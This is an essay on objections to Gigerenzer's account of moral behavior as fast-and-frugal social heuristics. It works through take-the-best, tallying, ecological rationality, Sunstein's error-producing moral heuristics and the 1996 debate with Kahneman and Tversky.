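# Objections to Explaining Moral Behavior by Fast-and-Frugal Heuristics

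## What it means to explain behavior by a heuristic

A heuristic is a way of deciding that uses only part of the available information. Psychologists first studied heuristics mainly in judgments of fact and choices about money. Some now apply the idea to moral behavior, such as helping a stranger, forgiving an injury, sharing a resource or obeying an order to hurt someone. The best-known proposal comes from Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. He thinks much moral behavior comes from a few simple rules, which are "fast and frugal" because they need little time and information. He also thinks the same rule can produce admirable or terrible conduct depending on where people use it. Philosophers and other psychologists have objected that the rules are vague, that researchers pick them after seeing the behavior, and that the account gives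 too small a role to character and reasons. Most of these objections depend on what an explanation by heuristic has to contain.

Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores part of the available information and does not optimize, meaning that it does not compute a maximum or a minimum. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, add that the process may be conscious or unconscious, so a heuristic is not the same as a gut reaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example of each. Baseball players catch fly balls by adjusting their running, without thinking, so that their angle of gaze stays constant. The pilots who landed a crippled airliner in the Hudson River used the same rule deliberately to work out that they could not reach a runway.

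### Cues and the three parts of a process model

A cue is a feature of the situation that a decision rule consults. The term goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how organisms use observable signs to infer things they cannot observe directly. For someone deciding whether to stop and help, a cue might be that the other person is bleeding. In a social heuristic, the cue is what other people do or expect, such as how most of one's friends behave.

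Explaining a decision by a heuristic takes more than a list of cues. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, also require a search rule (which cues to look up, and in what order), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule (how to choose based on the cues found). Together these make a process model, which states the steps by which a person reaches a decision in enough detail for a computer program to carry them out. In one of their examples, a person deciding whether to forgive someone goes through up to three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. The person stops and forgives at the first "no", and does not forgive if all three answers are "yes".

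Wang and colleagues contrast models of this kind with what they call one-word heuristics, labels such as "availability" that leave out one or more of the three parts. Anyone who proposes a heuristic for moral behavior also has to specify all three.

### Choosing which of two people to help

Suppose a volunteer has time to help only one of two people and wants to help whoever needs it more. She can find out three things about each of them: whether the person is injured, whether the person is alone, and whether the person has asked for help. Each cue has a validity, which is the share of correct inferences among the cases where the cue distinguishes the two people:

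v = C / (C + W)

Here C is the number of correct inferences and W is the number of wrong ones. If 50 earlier pairs each contained one injured and one uninjured person, and the injured person was needier in 45 of them, injury has a validity of 45/50, or 0.90. The other two validities in this example are 0.75 and 0.60.

| Cue | Validity | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | 0.90 | yes | no |
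| Alone | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Has asked for help | 0.60 | no | yes |

One rule she might use is take-the-best, a form of "one-reason decision making" that Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). They tested it on a question with a clear answer, which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Its search rule is to look up cues in order of validity, its stopping rule is to stop at the first cue on which the two options differ, and its decision rule is to choose the option that cue favors, or to guess if no cue separates them. Our volunteer checks for injury, finds that only A is injured, and helps A without learning that B is alone and has asked for help.

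In tallying, the volunteer counts the cues in each person's favor, treating them all as equally important, and picks the person with more. B wins by two to one. Even here the choice can depend on the stopping rule, so "people count reasons" is not a model until it specifies when they stop. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, the person looks up cues in random order and stops after a set number. A volunteer who stops after two would see both of B's cues a third of the time and choose B; otherwise she would see one cue on each side and have to guess. Over many such choices she would help B about two times in three, whereas a volunteer who counts all three cues would help B every time.

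A researcher would learn much less about her from most other pairs. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight profiles, and so 28 pairs of different profiles. In 19 of those pairs, one person has every cue the other has and at least one more. Wang and colleagues point out that take-the-best and any linear rule (one that adds up weighted cues) must agree in such cases, which are called dominance. The two heuristics also agree on an injured person who has asked for help against someone who is merely alone, and on an injured person who is alone against someone who has merely asked. In another six pairs the counts are equal, so a volunteer who tallies has to guess while one who uses take-the-best makes a definite choice, and it would take many repetitions to see the difference. The two heuristics give opposite answers only on the remaining pair, the one in the table. A researcher could therefore watch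 the volunteer make dozens of choices that all fit take-the-best and still have no evidence for it over tallying.

If she helps A, that counts against tallying but does not establish take-the-best. She may have weighed all the cues, giving injury 4 points, being alone 2 and asking for help 1, in which case A wins by 4 to 3. Wang and colleagues report a general result, proved by Martignon and Hoffrage, that adding up weighted cues leads to the same choices as take-the-best on every pair when each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it. Natural settings often come close to this agreement. In a 2013 analysis of 51 real data sets, which Wang and colleagues also report, Şimşek looked for three conditions, including dominance, that force take-the-best and a linear rule to agree. In half of the data sets, at least one of the conditions held for more than 90 percent of decisions.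 Wang and colleagues cite this figure to explain why such a simple rule performs so well. But it also means that it is harder to infer the rule from people's choices, because both rules would lead to the same choice in most of those decisions.

### Models of the process and models of the outcome

The 4-2-1 scheme could be a hypothesis about what the volunteer does in her head. It could also be an as-if model, which predicts her choices without claiming that her mind carries out the steps. The economist Milton Friedman defended such models in 1953, and much of economics still relies on them, assuming that people behave as if they maximized their welfare, whatever actually goes on in their minds. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, thought this left out what needed explaining. He had coined the term "bounded rationality" for decision making with limited knowledge and computing power,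 and his favorite example was chess. Choosing a move by the standard method of game theory would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Since people do play chess, they must choose their moves some other way, and Simon wanted to know how they do it.

Gigerenzer claims that people *use* heuristics, and correct forecasts of their choices are not enough to establish this, although a forecaster may need only an as-if model. The process model has further consequences that a researcher can check. If the volunteer uses take-the-best, she should not try to find out whether A is alone once she knows that only A is injured. A fourth fact in B's favor should not change her choice either, if it ranks below injury. If she adds up weights instead, she needs the whole table, and enough small facts in B's favor can outweigh the injury.

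If the researcher is free to adjust its three weights, a linear model can match either choice. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 match a volunteer who helps A, and weights of 1, 1 and 1 match one who helps B. Adjusting a model until it matches data already in hand is fitting. In an out-of-sample test, the researcher sets the weights on one batch of choices and then predicts a different batch. Take-the-best with a fixed cue order is easier to refute, since a volunteer who reliably helps B in the case above cannot be using it. But if the researcher may choose between take-the-best and tallying for each volunteer after seeing what that volunteer did, the two rules together can accommodate either choice, as the free weights do.

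Gigerenzer's group has long insisted on prediction over fitting, and the reason is statistical. For a model that estimates some quantity from limited data, the expected error breaks down as

total error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the systematic gap between the model's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one sample to another, and it tends to be higher in models with many adjustable numbers. A heuristic with few or none may therefore predict better than a richer model even though it is more biased. The formula is for squared error. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it does not hold in this form when an answer is simply right or wrong, as in picking the needier of two people, although a generalized version exists. In a comparison across 20 real-world tasks, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that take-the-best predicted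 new cases more accurately on average than multiple regression, with a larger advantage where data were sparse. Chater and colleagues later found that standard machine-learning methods, which the original comparison had left out, did just as well as take-the-best.

That contest concerns how well a rule predicts the world, such as which city is larger or which patient is having a heart attack. Predicting a person's behavior is a different task, and success at one does not imply success at the other. Wang and colleagues write that most claims about when heuristics succeed are prescriptive. These claims have the form "if the mind uses this heuristic in this environment, it will do well", which leaves open whether the mind does use it.

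### Describing behavior and evaluating it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people decide, a normative theory supplies the standard for judging a decision, and a prescriptive theory recommends how people with the abilities they have should meet that standard. The forgiveness model above is descriptive. Green and Mehr designed a similar set of questions to help emergency doctors decide which patients should go to the coronary care unit. Their model is prescriptive, and its standard is how many actual heart attacks it correctly identifies.

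Gigerenzer presents his account of moral behavior as descriptive, with prescriptive consequences. He intends it to explain how people act and to help them reach goals they already have, but says explicitly that it does not tell them what their moral goals should be. By "moral behavior" he means any behavior in a morally significant situation, bad as well as good. He also warns against confusing a process with its outcome, since whether someone used a heuristic or calculated carefully does not determine whether the decision was good.

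Moral cases make the separation harder to maintain than he allows. A cue's validity is calculated by counting right and wrong inferences, and the volunteer could compute it only because later events can reveal who needs help more. If she had asked whom she *ought* to help, she would have had nothing to count until somebody supplied a moral standard. A researcher who only wants to describe her can avoid this problem by asking which cue she puts first. But then the cue order reflects her priorities, and the results about accuracy no longer apply to it.

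### Two blades: mind and environment

Gigerenzer calls the degree to which a heuristic succeeds in a given environment its ecological rationality. Success is judged relative to other strategies and "as measured by some currency", such as accuracy, money or lives saved. In the volunteer's case, if the three cues err independently of one another, the odds that A is the needier person are 9 (0.90/0.10) for the injury, divided by 3 because B is alone and by 1.5 because B asked, which comes to 2 to 1 in A's favor. Take-the-best, which picks A, is therefore right more often than tallying, which picks B. If the same volunteer faced the same two people in a place where all three cues had a validity of 0.70, the odds would be 7 to 3 in favor of B, and tallying would do better.

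In *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, Lee and Zhang (2012) name two regularities that take-the-best relies on. Cues found early in the search must matter more than later ones, and the early cues must tend to predict what the later ones would show. When both hold, ignoring the rest of the information does little harm.

Simon compared the influences on behavior to a pair of scissors, whose two blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of ...". Nobody can understand how scissors cut by examining one blade. Gigerenzer applies this comparison to morality, arguing that theories of character and theories of moral reasoning describe only the mind, while behavior comes from both the mind and the environment. Simon remarked, however, that part of what a theorist treats as "environment" may lie inside the skin, since a decision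 maker also has to take limits on memory or running speed as given.

If no single rule does well everywhere, a person needs several. Gigerenzer uses the term "adaptive toolbox" for the heuristics available to a person and the simpler capacities those heuristics draw on, such as recognizing individuals or imitating them. In *Why Heuristics Work* (2008), he divides his program into a descriptive half, which studies what is in the toolbox and how people select from it, and a prescriptive half, which studies ecological rationality. Nobody has a complete inventory for moral behavior, and Gigerenzer offers his own list only as a starting point.

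Researchers explain moral behavior in four competing ways. Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that much of it comes from simple social heuristics, which lead to good or bad results depending on the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others agree that people rely on moral rules of thumb but think these rules cause systematic errors, because people often answer an easier question instead of the hard one. Defenders of a "moral grammar", such as John Mikhail and Marc Hauser, argue that moral judgment depends on how an action's causes, intentions and effects fit together, which a list of cues does not capture. Philosophers and psychologists in a long tradition hold that people often act as they do because they see a moral reason to, one that they can state, question and revise.

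## The case for moral behavior as simple social heuristics

Gigerenzer first made his case in a book chapter, *Moral Intuition = Fast and Frugal Heuristics?* (2008). He developed it in *Moral Satisficing* (2010) and returned to it in *Moral Intuition* (2023), a chapter of his book *The Intelligence of Intuition*. The review of the 2008 volume, *Moral Psychology, Volume 2*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his central thesis as the modest one that simple heuristics can influence morally significant actions, which hardly anyone would deny. By 2010 he was making the bolder claim that much of moral behavior, though not all of it, comes from heuristics. He supports this by arguing that people usually cannot calculate the best action, and that a simple rule sometimes does better than the calculation would.

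### Large worlds

Many economists and moral philosophers think of a good decision as the one with the best expected consequences. Blaise Pascal applied this method in the 17th century to the question of whether to believe in God. The decision maker lists an action's possible consequences, multiplies the value x of each by its probability p, and adds up the results:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The rational choice is the action with the highest expected value. The economist Gary Becker said he once used this method when he was late for an examination and had to choose between a parking lot and an illegal spot on the street. If the fine was, say, $40 and the chance of a ticket was one in ten, parking on the street would cost him $4 on average, so he should park there if the lot cost more.

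Becker could do the calculation because he was in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where the decision maker knows all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities. In a large world, some of these are unknown and surprises can happen. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes two ways in which calculating the best action becomes impossible. A problem can be intractable, like Simon's example of chess, with too many possibilities for any mind or computer to go through. Or it can be uncertain, meaning that nobody can list in advance what might happen, as in Savage's example of planning a picnic. Savage excluded both kinds of problem from his theory.

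Gigerenzer thinks most moral choices are of this sort. Someone deciding whether to get divorced can't list every possible consequence for the children, let alone assign each a probability. Pascal could not supply the numbers for his wager, and atheists such as Richard Dawkins have since used other numbers to reach the opposite conclusion. Gigerenzer objects that either side can pick the probabilities and values that justify what it already believed.

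Gigerenzer uses a theorem from welfare economics, the 1956 theory of the second best, to answer the usual reply that maximizing is still the right ideal and people should get as close to it as they can. If the best outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily improve the outcome and can make it worse. In a standard sort of example, breaking up a polluting monopoly removes one departure from the ideal, but the new competitors may produce more and so pollute more, which could leave everyone worse off. The theorem removes the guarantee that a closer approximation to the ideal is better, but it doesn't show that approximating usually fails or that a heuristic would do better.

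This argument also doesn't establish how people actually behave. If people cannot maximize in large worlds, they must do something else there, but they could be roughly weighing a few likely consequences rather than following one of Gigerenzer's rules. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, three commentators in the 2008 volume, Sunstein, Julia Driver and Don Loeb, concentrated their criticism instead on what Gigerenzer's view led him to conclude about consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. He had argued that maximizing theories demand impossible computations, use imprecise criteria and make it hard for people to trust one another. These are objections to a standard for conduct, so his description of behavior could be right even if they fail.

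### Why ignoring information can improve accuracy

In slides for an October lecture, Gigerenzer (2008) listed four misconceptions about heuristics. One was the usual textbook explanation that people use heuristics to save effort, giving up some accuracy. Another was that people use them only in routine decisions of little importance.

His favorite counterexample comes from finance. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the best mix of investments, but for his own retirement savings he used 1/N, which divides the money equally among the N options without estimating anything about their returns. Markowitz's method requires estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return fluctuates (its variance), and how it moves with the return on every other asset (their covariance). For 50 assets, the investor has to estimate 50 averages, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances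 from past prices, a total of 1,325 numbers.

Gigerenzer reports that 1/N did better than the optimizing method on various financial criteria, even when the optimizing method had ten years of stock data to learn from. He also cites a 2009 paper by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal for the estimate that, with 50 assets, the optimizing method would need about 500 years of data to outperform 1/N. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has 500 years of stock data.

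The reason is the balance of bias and variance described above, and a simplified calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose that errors in estimation cost the optimizer about ck/T, where k is how many numbers the method has to estimate, T is the years of data and c reflects how noisy the data are. The user of 1/N loses a fixed amount b², because equal shares are not exactly the best shares. The optimizer then wins only if

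ck/T < b², or equivalently T > ck/b²

The optimizer takes longer to outperform the heuristic when there are more assets or prices are noisier. It does so sooner when the best shares are very unequal, because b² is then large. Neither method is better in general, so Gigerenzer asks which environments favor each one.

He applies the point to morality by analogy. A person who tried to maximize the good in a large world would have to estimate probabilities and values from very little experience, and errors in those estimates could outweigh the gains from calculating. This is a fair warning to anyone who tries to maximize. But the investor can check the result in money, and the example gives no reason to think that equal division is the right rule for any particular moral problem.

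It also leaves open whether people decide this way. Gigerenzer cites some studies of experts on that question. Managers at airlines and clothing companies predict that customers have gone for good if they have bought nothing in nine months, and this single cue did better than a sophisticated statistical model. British magistrates appear to decide on bail with a short series of yes-or-no questions, and most professional burglars chose targets in line with take-the-best. The magistrates and burglars are more useful evidence for a theory of moral behavior because their choices affected other people.

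### Four rules and what they produce

*Moral Satisficing* proposes four heuristics. The first is imitate-your-peers, which means doing what most of one's peers do. People who follow it may give to charity because their friends do, or discriminate against a minority for the same reason. Gigerenzer thinks this rule can coordinate behavior in a wide range of situations, since following it only requires watching other people. A variant is to imitate someone successful instead of the majority.

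The equality heuristic applies 1/N to any resource, dividing it equally. Many parents try to divide their time this way. Gigerenzer uses a result from Hertwig, Davis and Sulloway (2002) to show how far a rule's results can depart from its purpose. Suppose that children are born three years apart and leave home at 18, and that their parents have the same amount of time to give every year and always split it equally among the children at home. The table shows each child's total, in years of the parents' full attention.

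| Family | First-born | Second-born | Third-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children | 10.5 | 10.5 | |
| Three children | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

Parents of three who treat their children fairly every day still give the middle child less in total, because the oldest and youngest each have a period alone with the parents and the middle child never does. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the parents had favorites.

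In repeated dealings with the same person, someone following tit-for-tat cooperates at the first meeting and then copies whatever the other person did last, ignoring everything earlier. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, and two constant defectors earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector gets 9 points to the defector's 14. So the rule does well among people who are willing to cooperate, and slightly worse than constant defection among people who aren't.

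Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two players using it is nasty once by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the feud never ends. Gigerenzer suggests changing one part of the rule, so that a player remembers the other's last two moves and turns nasty only after two nasty acts in a row. A single mistake then doesn't start a feud. He uses this to illustrate how people might build new heuristics by altering parts of old ones.

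The last is the default heuristic: if there is a default, do nothing about it. Gigerenzer's main example is organ donation. Countries that register everyone unless they object have far more potential donors than countries that ask people to sign up.

Gigerenzer picked these rules because each can coordinate a group, though they have little to do with right and wrong as such. He follows Darwin, who thought that morality evolved because tribes whose members were loyal and ready to help one another would win out over other tribes. If that is right, he reasons, the heuristics behind moral behavior should include those that hold groups together, whatever the group is doing. One of his examples from 2008, "Don't break ranks", fits this description. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Report 2009–2010* adds that people in social settings have goals besides accuracy, such as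 making a choice that they can defend to others or that will create a consensus. A rule may serve those goals even if it predicts poorly.

### Behavior as a function of mind and environment

Gigerenzer draws two hypotheses from all this. He writes the first as a formula:

moral behavior = f(mind, environment)

Tit-for-tat illustrates Gigerenzer's point that the same rule can produce kind or nasty behavior, depending on the situation. A wife who follows it will be kind for decades to a husband who is kind. If she had married a man who was always nasty to her, the same rule would have made her nasty too. Explaining her conduct by a kind or unkind character would be wrong in both marriages, because she follows the same rule in each. Gigerenzer's best-known evidence for the power of the situation is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed instructions to give what they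 believed were painful electric shocks.

Gigerenzer also expects from this hypothesis that people will often act against their stated values, particularly when their environment works against those values. He cites a 2009 study by Rosenbaum of American teenagers who had publicly pledged to abstain from sex before marriage. They were as likely to have premarital sex as similar teenagers who had made no pledge, and pledgers who had sex were less likely to use contraception. Gigerenzer suggests that both groups were imitating their peers. If they did so without realizing it, and believed that they were in full control of their behavior, that would also explain why the pledgers were unprepared. This is plausible, but the finding that the pledge made no difference to premarital sex does not show imitation. Showing that would require knowing what each teenager's friends were doing and whether the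 teenager's behavior followed it.

If the environment shapes what people do, then whether someone acts well is partly a matter of luck. Philosophers call this moral luck, and some find it troubling because we generally think people deserve blame only for what they control. Gigerenzer accepts moral luck and suggests making use of it by changing environments, which can be easier than changing people's characters. He writes in the summary of his 2023 chapter that virtue is found "not only in people, but also in environments".

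Gigerenzer also recommends changing research methods. Psychologists who test people one at a time, with written dilemmas about runaway trolleys, remove the peers whom those people might imitate and the uncertainty that makes heuristics useful. He wants studies of groups, in natural settings, that record what people do as well as what they say. This is reasonable, but it makes his own theory harder to test because researchers have much less control over natural settings.

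### The same rules for moral and non-moral choices

The second hypothesis is that people use the same social heuristics for moral and non-moral choices. Gigerenzer calls the line between moral matters and matters of personal taste the "moral rim", and points out that it moves. Europeans long treated smoking near others, eating meat and wasting energy as private choices, but many now see them as moral issues. In the biblical story of Lot, hospitality was so serious a duty that he offered his daughters to a mob to protect his guests. Gigerenzer conjectures that people's heuristics stay the same when the rim moves.

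His best evidence concerns defaults. When the German town of Schönau made "green" electricity the default, almost everyone stayed with it, although nearly half of the citizens had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where the default was conventional power, only about 1 percent switched to green. Car insurance, which few people regard as a moral matter, shows a similar pattern. In Pennsylvania, the default was an expensive policy with a full right to sue, and 79 percent of drivers had it. In New Jersey, the default was a cheaper policy that restricted the right to sue, and only 30 percent bought the expensive one.

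Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, defend a broader version of the hypothesis, that social intelligence as a whole does not differ in kind from non-social intelligence. They discuss the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half or close to it, though a purely selfish proposer facing an equally selfish responder would offer as little as possible. Economists have explained this by adding a dislike of inequality to the quantity that each player supposedly maximizes. Hertwig and Herzog call this a repair job, a phrase they take from the economist Reinhard Selten, and would rather replace maximization with simple rules. But an equal split fits both accounts, since a player could reach it by following 1/N or by maximizing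 with a strong enough dislike of inequality.

Gigerenzer avoids the term "moral heuristics" because of this hypothesis. The term would suggest that people use one set of rules for moral problems and another for all other problems. Lapsley and Hill (2008), in *On dual processing and heuristic approaches to moral cognition*, nonetheless classify his theory as one of "fast-and-frugal moral heuristics".

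Gigerenzer rejects a special moral grammar for the same reason. Hauser had proposed that humans are born with moral principles such as "don't kill", "don't steal or lie" and "care for children and the weak". Gigerenzer sides with the philosopher Robert Pippin, who replied that these may be our values, but other societies have sold children into slavery or driven unmarried pregnant women to suicide with a clear conscience. Gigerenzer adds that terrorists and the Mafia have moral principles too. In his view, Hauser mistakes present-day Christian humanist values for the workings of the mind, while a rule such as imitate-your-peers can account for both kind and cruel societies.

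The argument works better against a fixed list of commandments than against the theory that Hauser, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman set out in 2008. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they held that the principles are universal but that each culture sets its own exceptions, so cultural differences alone don't refute the theory. Gigerenzer also points to brain-imaging studies that found no area or pattern of activity specific to moral decisions. But the philosopher Ron Mallon, himself a critic of the moral grammar, observed in the same volume that several scattered mechanisms could together function as a moral faculty. In that case, researchers should not expect to find a single moral area in the brain.

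### What Gigerenzer concedes

Gigerenzer describes *Moral Satisficing* as an invitation to discuss morality in terms of bounded rationality, and "by no means a fully fledged theory". He has neither a complete list of heuristics nor a systematic theory of the social environments that trigger them. He gives only some examples and suggests that researchers could build such a theory from existing work, including the anthropologist Alan Fiske's classification of relationships. He grants that one situation can trigger two conflicting heuristics, as when an authority gives an order and a peer refuses to obey it.

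Gigerenzer also leaves room for character and deliberation. He accepts that differences in character matter, as long as researchers study how they show up in particular environments. He allows that the people who do override defaults may be calculating consequences or following the golden rule. In 2023 he went further and said it was misleading to start by opposing intuition to reasoning. People may deliberate their way to a rule that later becomes automatic, or judge by intuition and find the justification afterwards.

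Gigerenzer says that nobody knows whether the people who rely on defaults in moral matters also rely on them elsewhere, which bears directly on his second hypothesis. The studies of electricity and insurance compare whole towns and states, so they show that defaults matter in both areas but not that one mental process is responsible. If the residents who kept their green electricity also tended to keep whatever insurance policy they were given, that would be some evidence for a single heuristic. If the two groups hardly overlapped, people might be keeping defaults for quite different reasons, such as indifference in one case and trust in the town council in the other.

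## The case for moral heuristics as a source of systematic error

Sticking with defaults may be a sensible rule, but a sensible rule can still give the wrong answer in a particular case. Cass Sunstein builds his account of moral judgment around such cases. His approach comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed in the early 1970s that people judge probabilities and quantities with a few mental shortcuts, which are often useful but lead to predictable errors. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already extended the idea to morality in the 1990s. He thought that people treat rules such as "harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions" as always valid, even when following them makes everyone worse off.

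### Answering an easier question

In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that such shortcuts work by what they called attribute substitution. When someone finds it hard to judge one thing (the target attribute), she judges something easier (the heuristic attribute) and gives the result as her answer to the original question, usually without noticing the switch. For example, someone who doesn't know whether more people die by suicide or by homicide may choose the one she can more easily recall examples of. If the news covers homicides more than suicides, she will probably get the answer wrong.

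This idea of a heuristic differs from Gigerenzer's. The volunteer who used take-the-best ignored some of the facts, but she was still trying to work out who needed help more. If she had substituted one attribute for another, she might have asked whose situation upset her more, then helped that person, believing he was the needier one. She would be wrong whenever the other person needed help more.

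Sunstein thinks people substitute an easier question when they have to judge what morality or the law requires. His lighthearted example is the American law student who cannot work out a constitutional question, asks what Justice Antonin Scalia would think, and then either follows him or does the opposite. More often, he thinks, people apply a rule that makes sense in familiar cases to cases where the reasons for it no longer hold. He explains opposition to tradable pollution permits by the rule that nobody should be able to pay for permission to do wrong. That rule is right about assault, where the ideal amount is zero, but some pollution is a by-product of things people want, such as electricity. He explains much of the opposition to cloning and genetically modified food by the rule "do not tamper with nature".

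### Punishment and air bags

Suppose a court has to decide how much a company should pay for the harm it has done. If the aim is to deter companies from causing harm that costs more than preventing it, the award should depend on how often they are caught. A company that causes harm H and has to pay with probability p will expect to pay the full cost of the harm only if the award D satisfies

pD = H, or equivalently D = H/p

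For a harm of $1 million, the award should be $2 million if victims succeed in half of such cases, and $10 million if they succeed in one in ten.

Sunstein thinks most people never ask this question and instead choose a penalty to match how outrageous the company's behavior was, which he calls the outrage heuristic. He and his colleagues tested this in two experiments, published in 2000. In one, people who read the same case with very different probabilities of detection awarded about the same punitive damages. In the other, strong majorities disapproved of both reducing penalties because detection was likely and raising them because it was unlikely. Baron and Ilana Ritov had found something similar with cases about vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, they told people that a higher penalty would push the company to make a safer product. In another, they said it would make the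 company more likely to drop the product, leaving only less safe ones for sale. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both.

People judging by outrage would give these answers, since an act is no less outrageous when its victims are likely to win in court. But someone who believes, on reflection, that wrongdoers should get what they deserve would give the same answers. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggested another explanation, which is that people know a court's job is only to decide what this defendant deserves, and that legislatures and agencies deal with the wider consequences. A juror who learns only that detection is rare also doesn't know how much wrongdoing a higher penalty would prevent, so it may be reasonable for her to ignore the probability of detection. One could test this by asking people to act as legislators and giving them the missing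 information. If they still ignored the probability, Anderson's explanation would look much weaker.

Sunstein also cites experiments that Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. They asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, the driver of Car A had a 2 percent chance of dying from the crash. The driver of Car B had a 1 percent chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01 percent chance of being killed by the air bag. More than two-thirds of the participants chose Car A, although its total risk was almost twice as high. People who had to choose between a 2 percent risk and a 1.01 percent risk, with no air bag involved, chose the lower one, so the participants who chose Car A hadn't misunderstood the numbers.

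Sunstein attributed this to the rule "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust". The rule works well for babysitters and security guards, but an air bag can't betray anyone. Koehler and Gershoff defended the participants, arguing that when a safety device kills someone, people lose trust in manufacturers and regulators, which is a real harm. Sunstein called this argument circular, since people would lose less trust if they were less averse to betrayal.

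The air bag case is a better demonstration of error than the punishment case, because almost anyone buying a safe car wants to survive a crash. But it is less clearly about morality. Sunstein admits the participants may have been expressing a taste, and he suggests repeating the experiment with people buying for friends or relatives. The philosopher Paul Weirich doubted that they were following the betrayal rule. Patients accept anesthesia, though it occasionally kills people it is supposed to help. If the betrayal rule covers air bags but not anesthesia, some further condition must determine when people apply it, and Sunstein doesn't say what that condition is.

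Ulrike Hahn, John-Mark Frost and Greg Maio, psychologists at Cardiff University, objected more generally to how Sunstein identifies heuristics. Most of his heuristics are statements about right and wrong, and he supports each one by finding a case where it gives a bad answer. They argued that every legal or moral rule eventually gives a bad answer in some case, which is why legal systems keep adding exceptions. Finding an exception therefore doesn't show that people were using a shortcut. Sunstein replied that it is still worth knowing where people object strongly to something that isn't wrong. That may be useful to a legislator, but it doesn't answer the psychological question of whether those people are using a shortcut.

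### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer had been making a similar complaint about Kahneman and Tversky's work on probability for years. In 1991 he wrote that their "biases are not biases" and that their heuristics were "meant to explain what does not exist". Part of his argument was philosophical. Frequentist statisticians think that probabilities apply only to repeated events, so for them a judgment about a single event cannot break the laws of probability. He also argued that the errors largely vanished when researchers asked about frequencies.

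Both arguments applied to the best-known example in the field. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any A and B

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

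Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to a heuristic they called representativeness, in which people judge how probable a description is by how well it resembles Linda.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that Gigerenzer had attacked a position they didn't hold. He had written as if all their work concerned the probability of single events, but by their count only two of the twelve biases in their main 1974 article did. He had also described their heuristics as insensitive to how a problem is worded, when they had studied the effects of wording for years and had found in 1983 that asking about frequencies reduced conjunction errors. When they asked what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of participants gave the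 higher figure to the narrower group. Only 25 percent did so when asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and only 11 percent when the order of the questions was reversed as well.

They also argued that errors survive in judgments of frequency. People estimated that four pages of a novel would contain nearly three times as many seven-letter words ending in "ing" as seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position, though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. In one study of confidence, asking about frequency turned overconfidence into underconfidence. Students got 72 percent of the questions right and were 81 percent confident on average in their individual answers, but on average they estimated that they had answered only 63 percent correctly overall.

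In a new test, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and 64 percent of them respected the conjunction rule. Two other groups each estimated only one of these numbers, and the median answers were "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people rely on resemblance even when they estimate frequencies, and correct themselves only if they can see that one group includes the other.

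In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) denied claiming that frequency questions always remove errors. He and his colleagues had proposed models of when such questions help and when they don't. For instance, people follow the rules of probability about three times as often when a problem gives absolute frequencies, because the calculation then takes fewer steps. He also disputed the count of biases, finding thirteen in the 1974 article, five of them involving single events. Kahneman and Tversky had accused him of ignoring the 1983 finding in articles that, he pointed out, all cited it.

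Gigerenzer's main reply to Kahneman and Tversky was that they judged people by norms that were too narrow. He argued that they took a rule from probability theory, invented a story to fit it, and counted every departure from the rule as an error, without asking how people understood the story. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English. Between 20 and 50 percent of participants also seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, because the other option says she is both. Under that reading, neither option includes the other, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply. Gigerenzer thought that working out what a speaker means is a form of intelligence that no computer program had yet mastered, and that researchers were mistaking it for an illusion.

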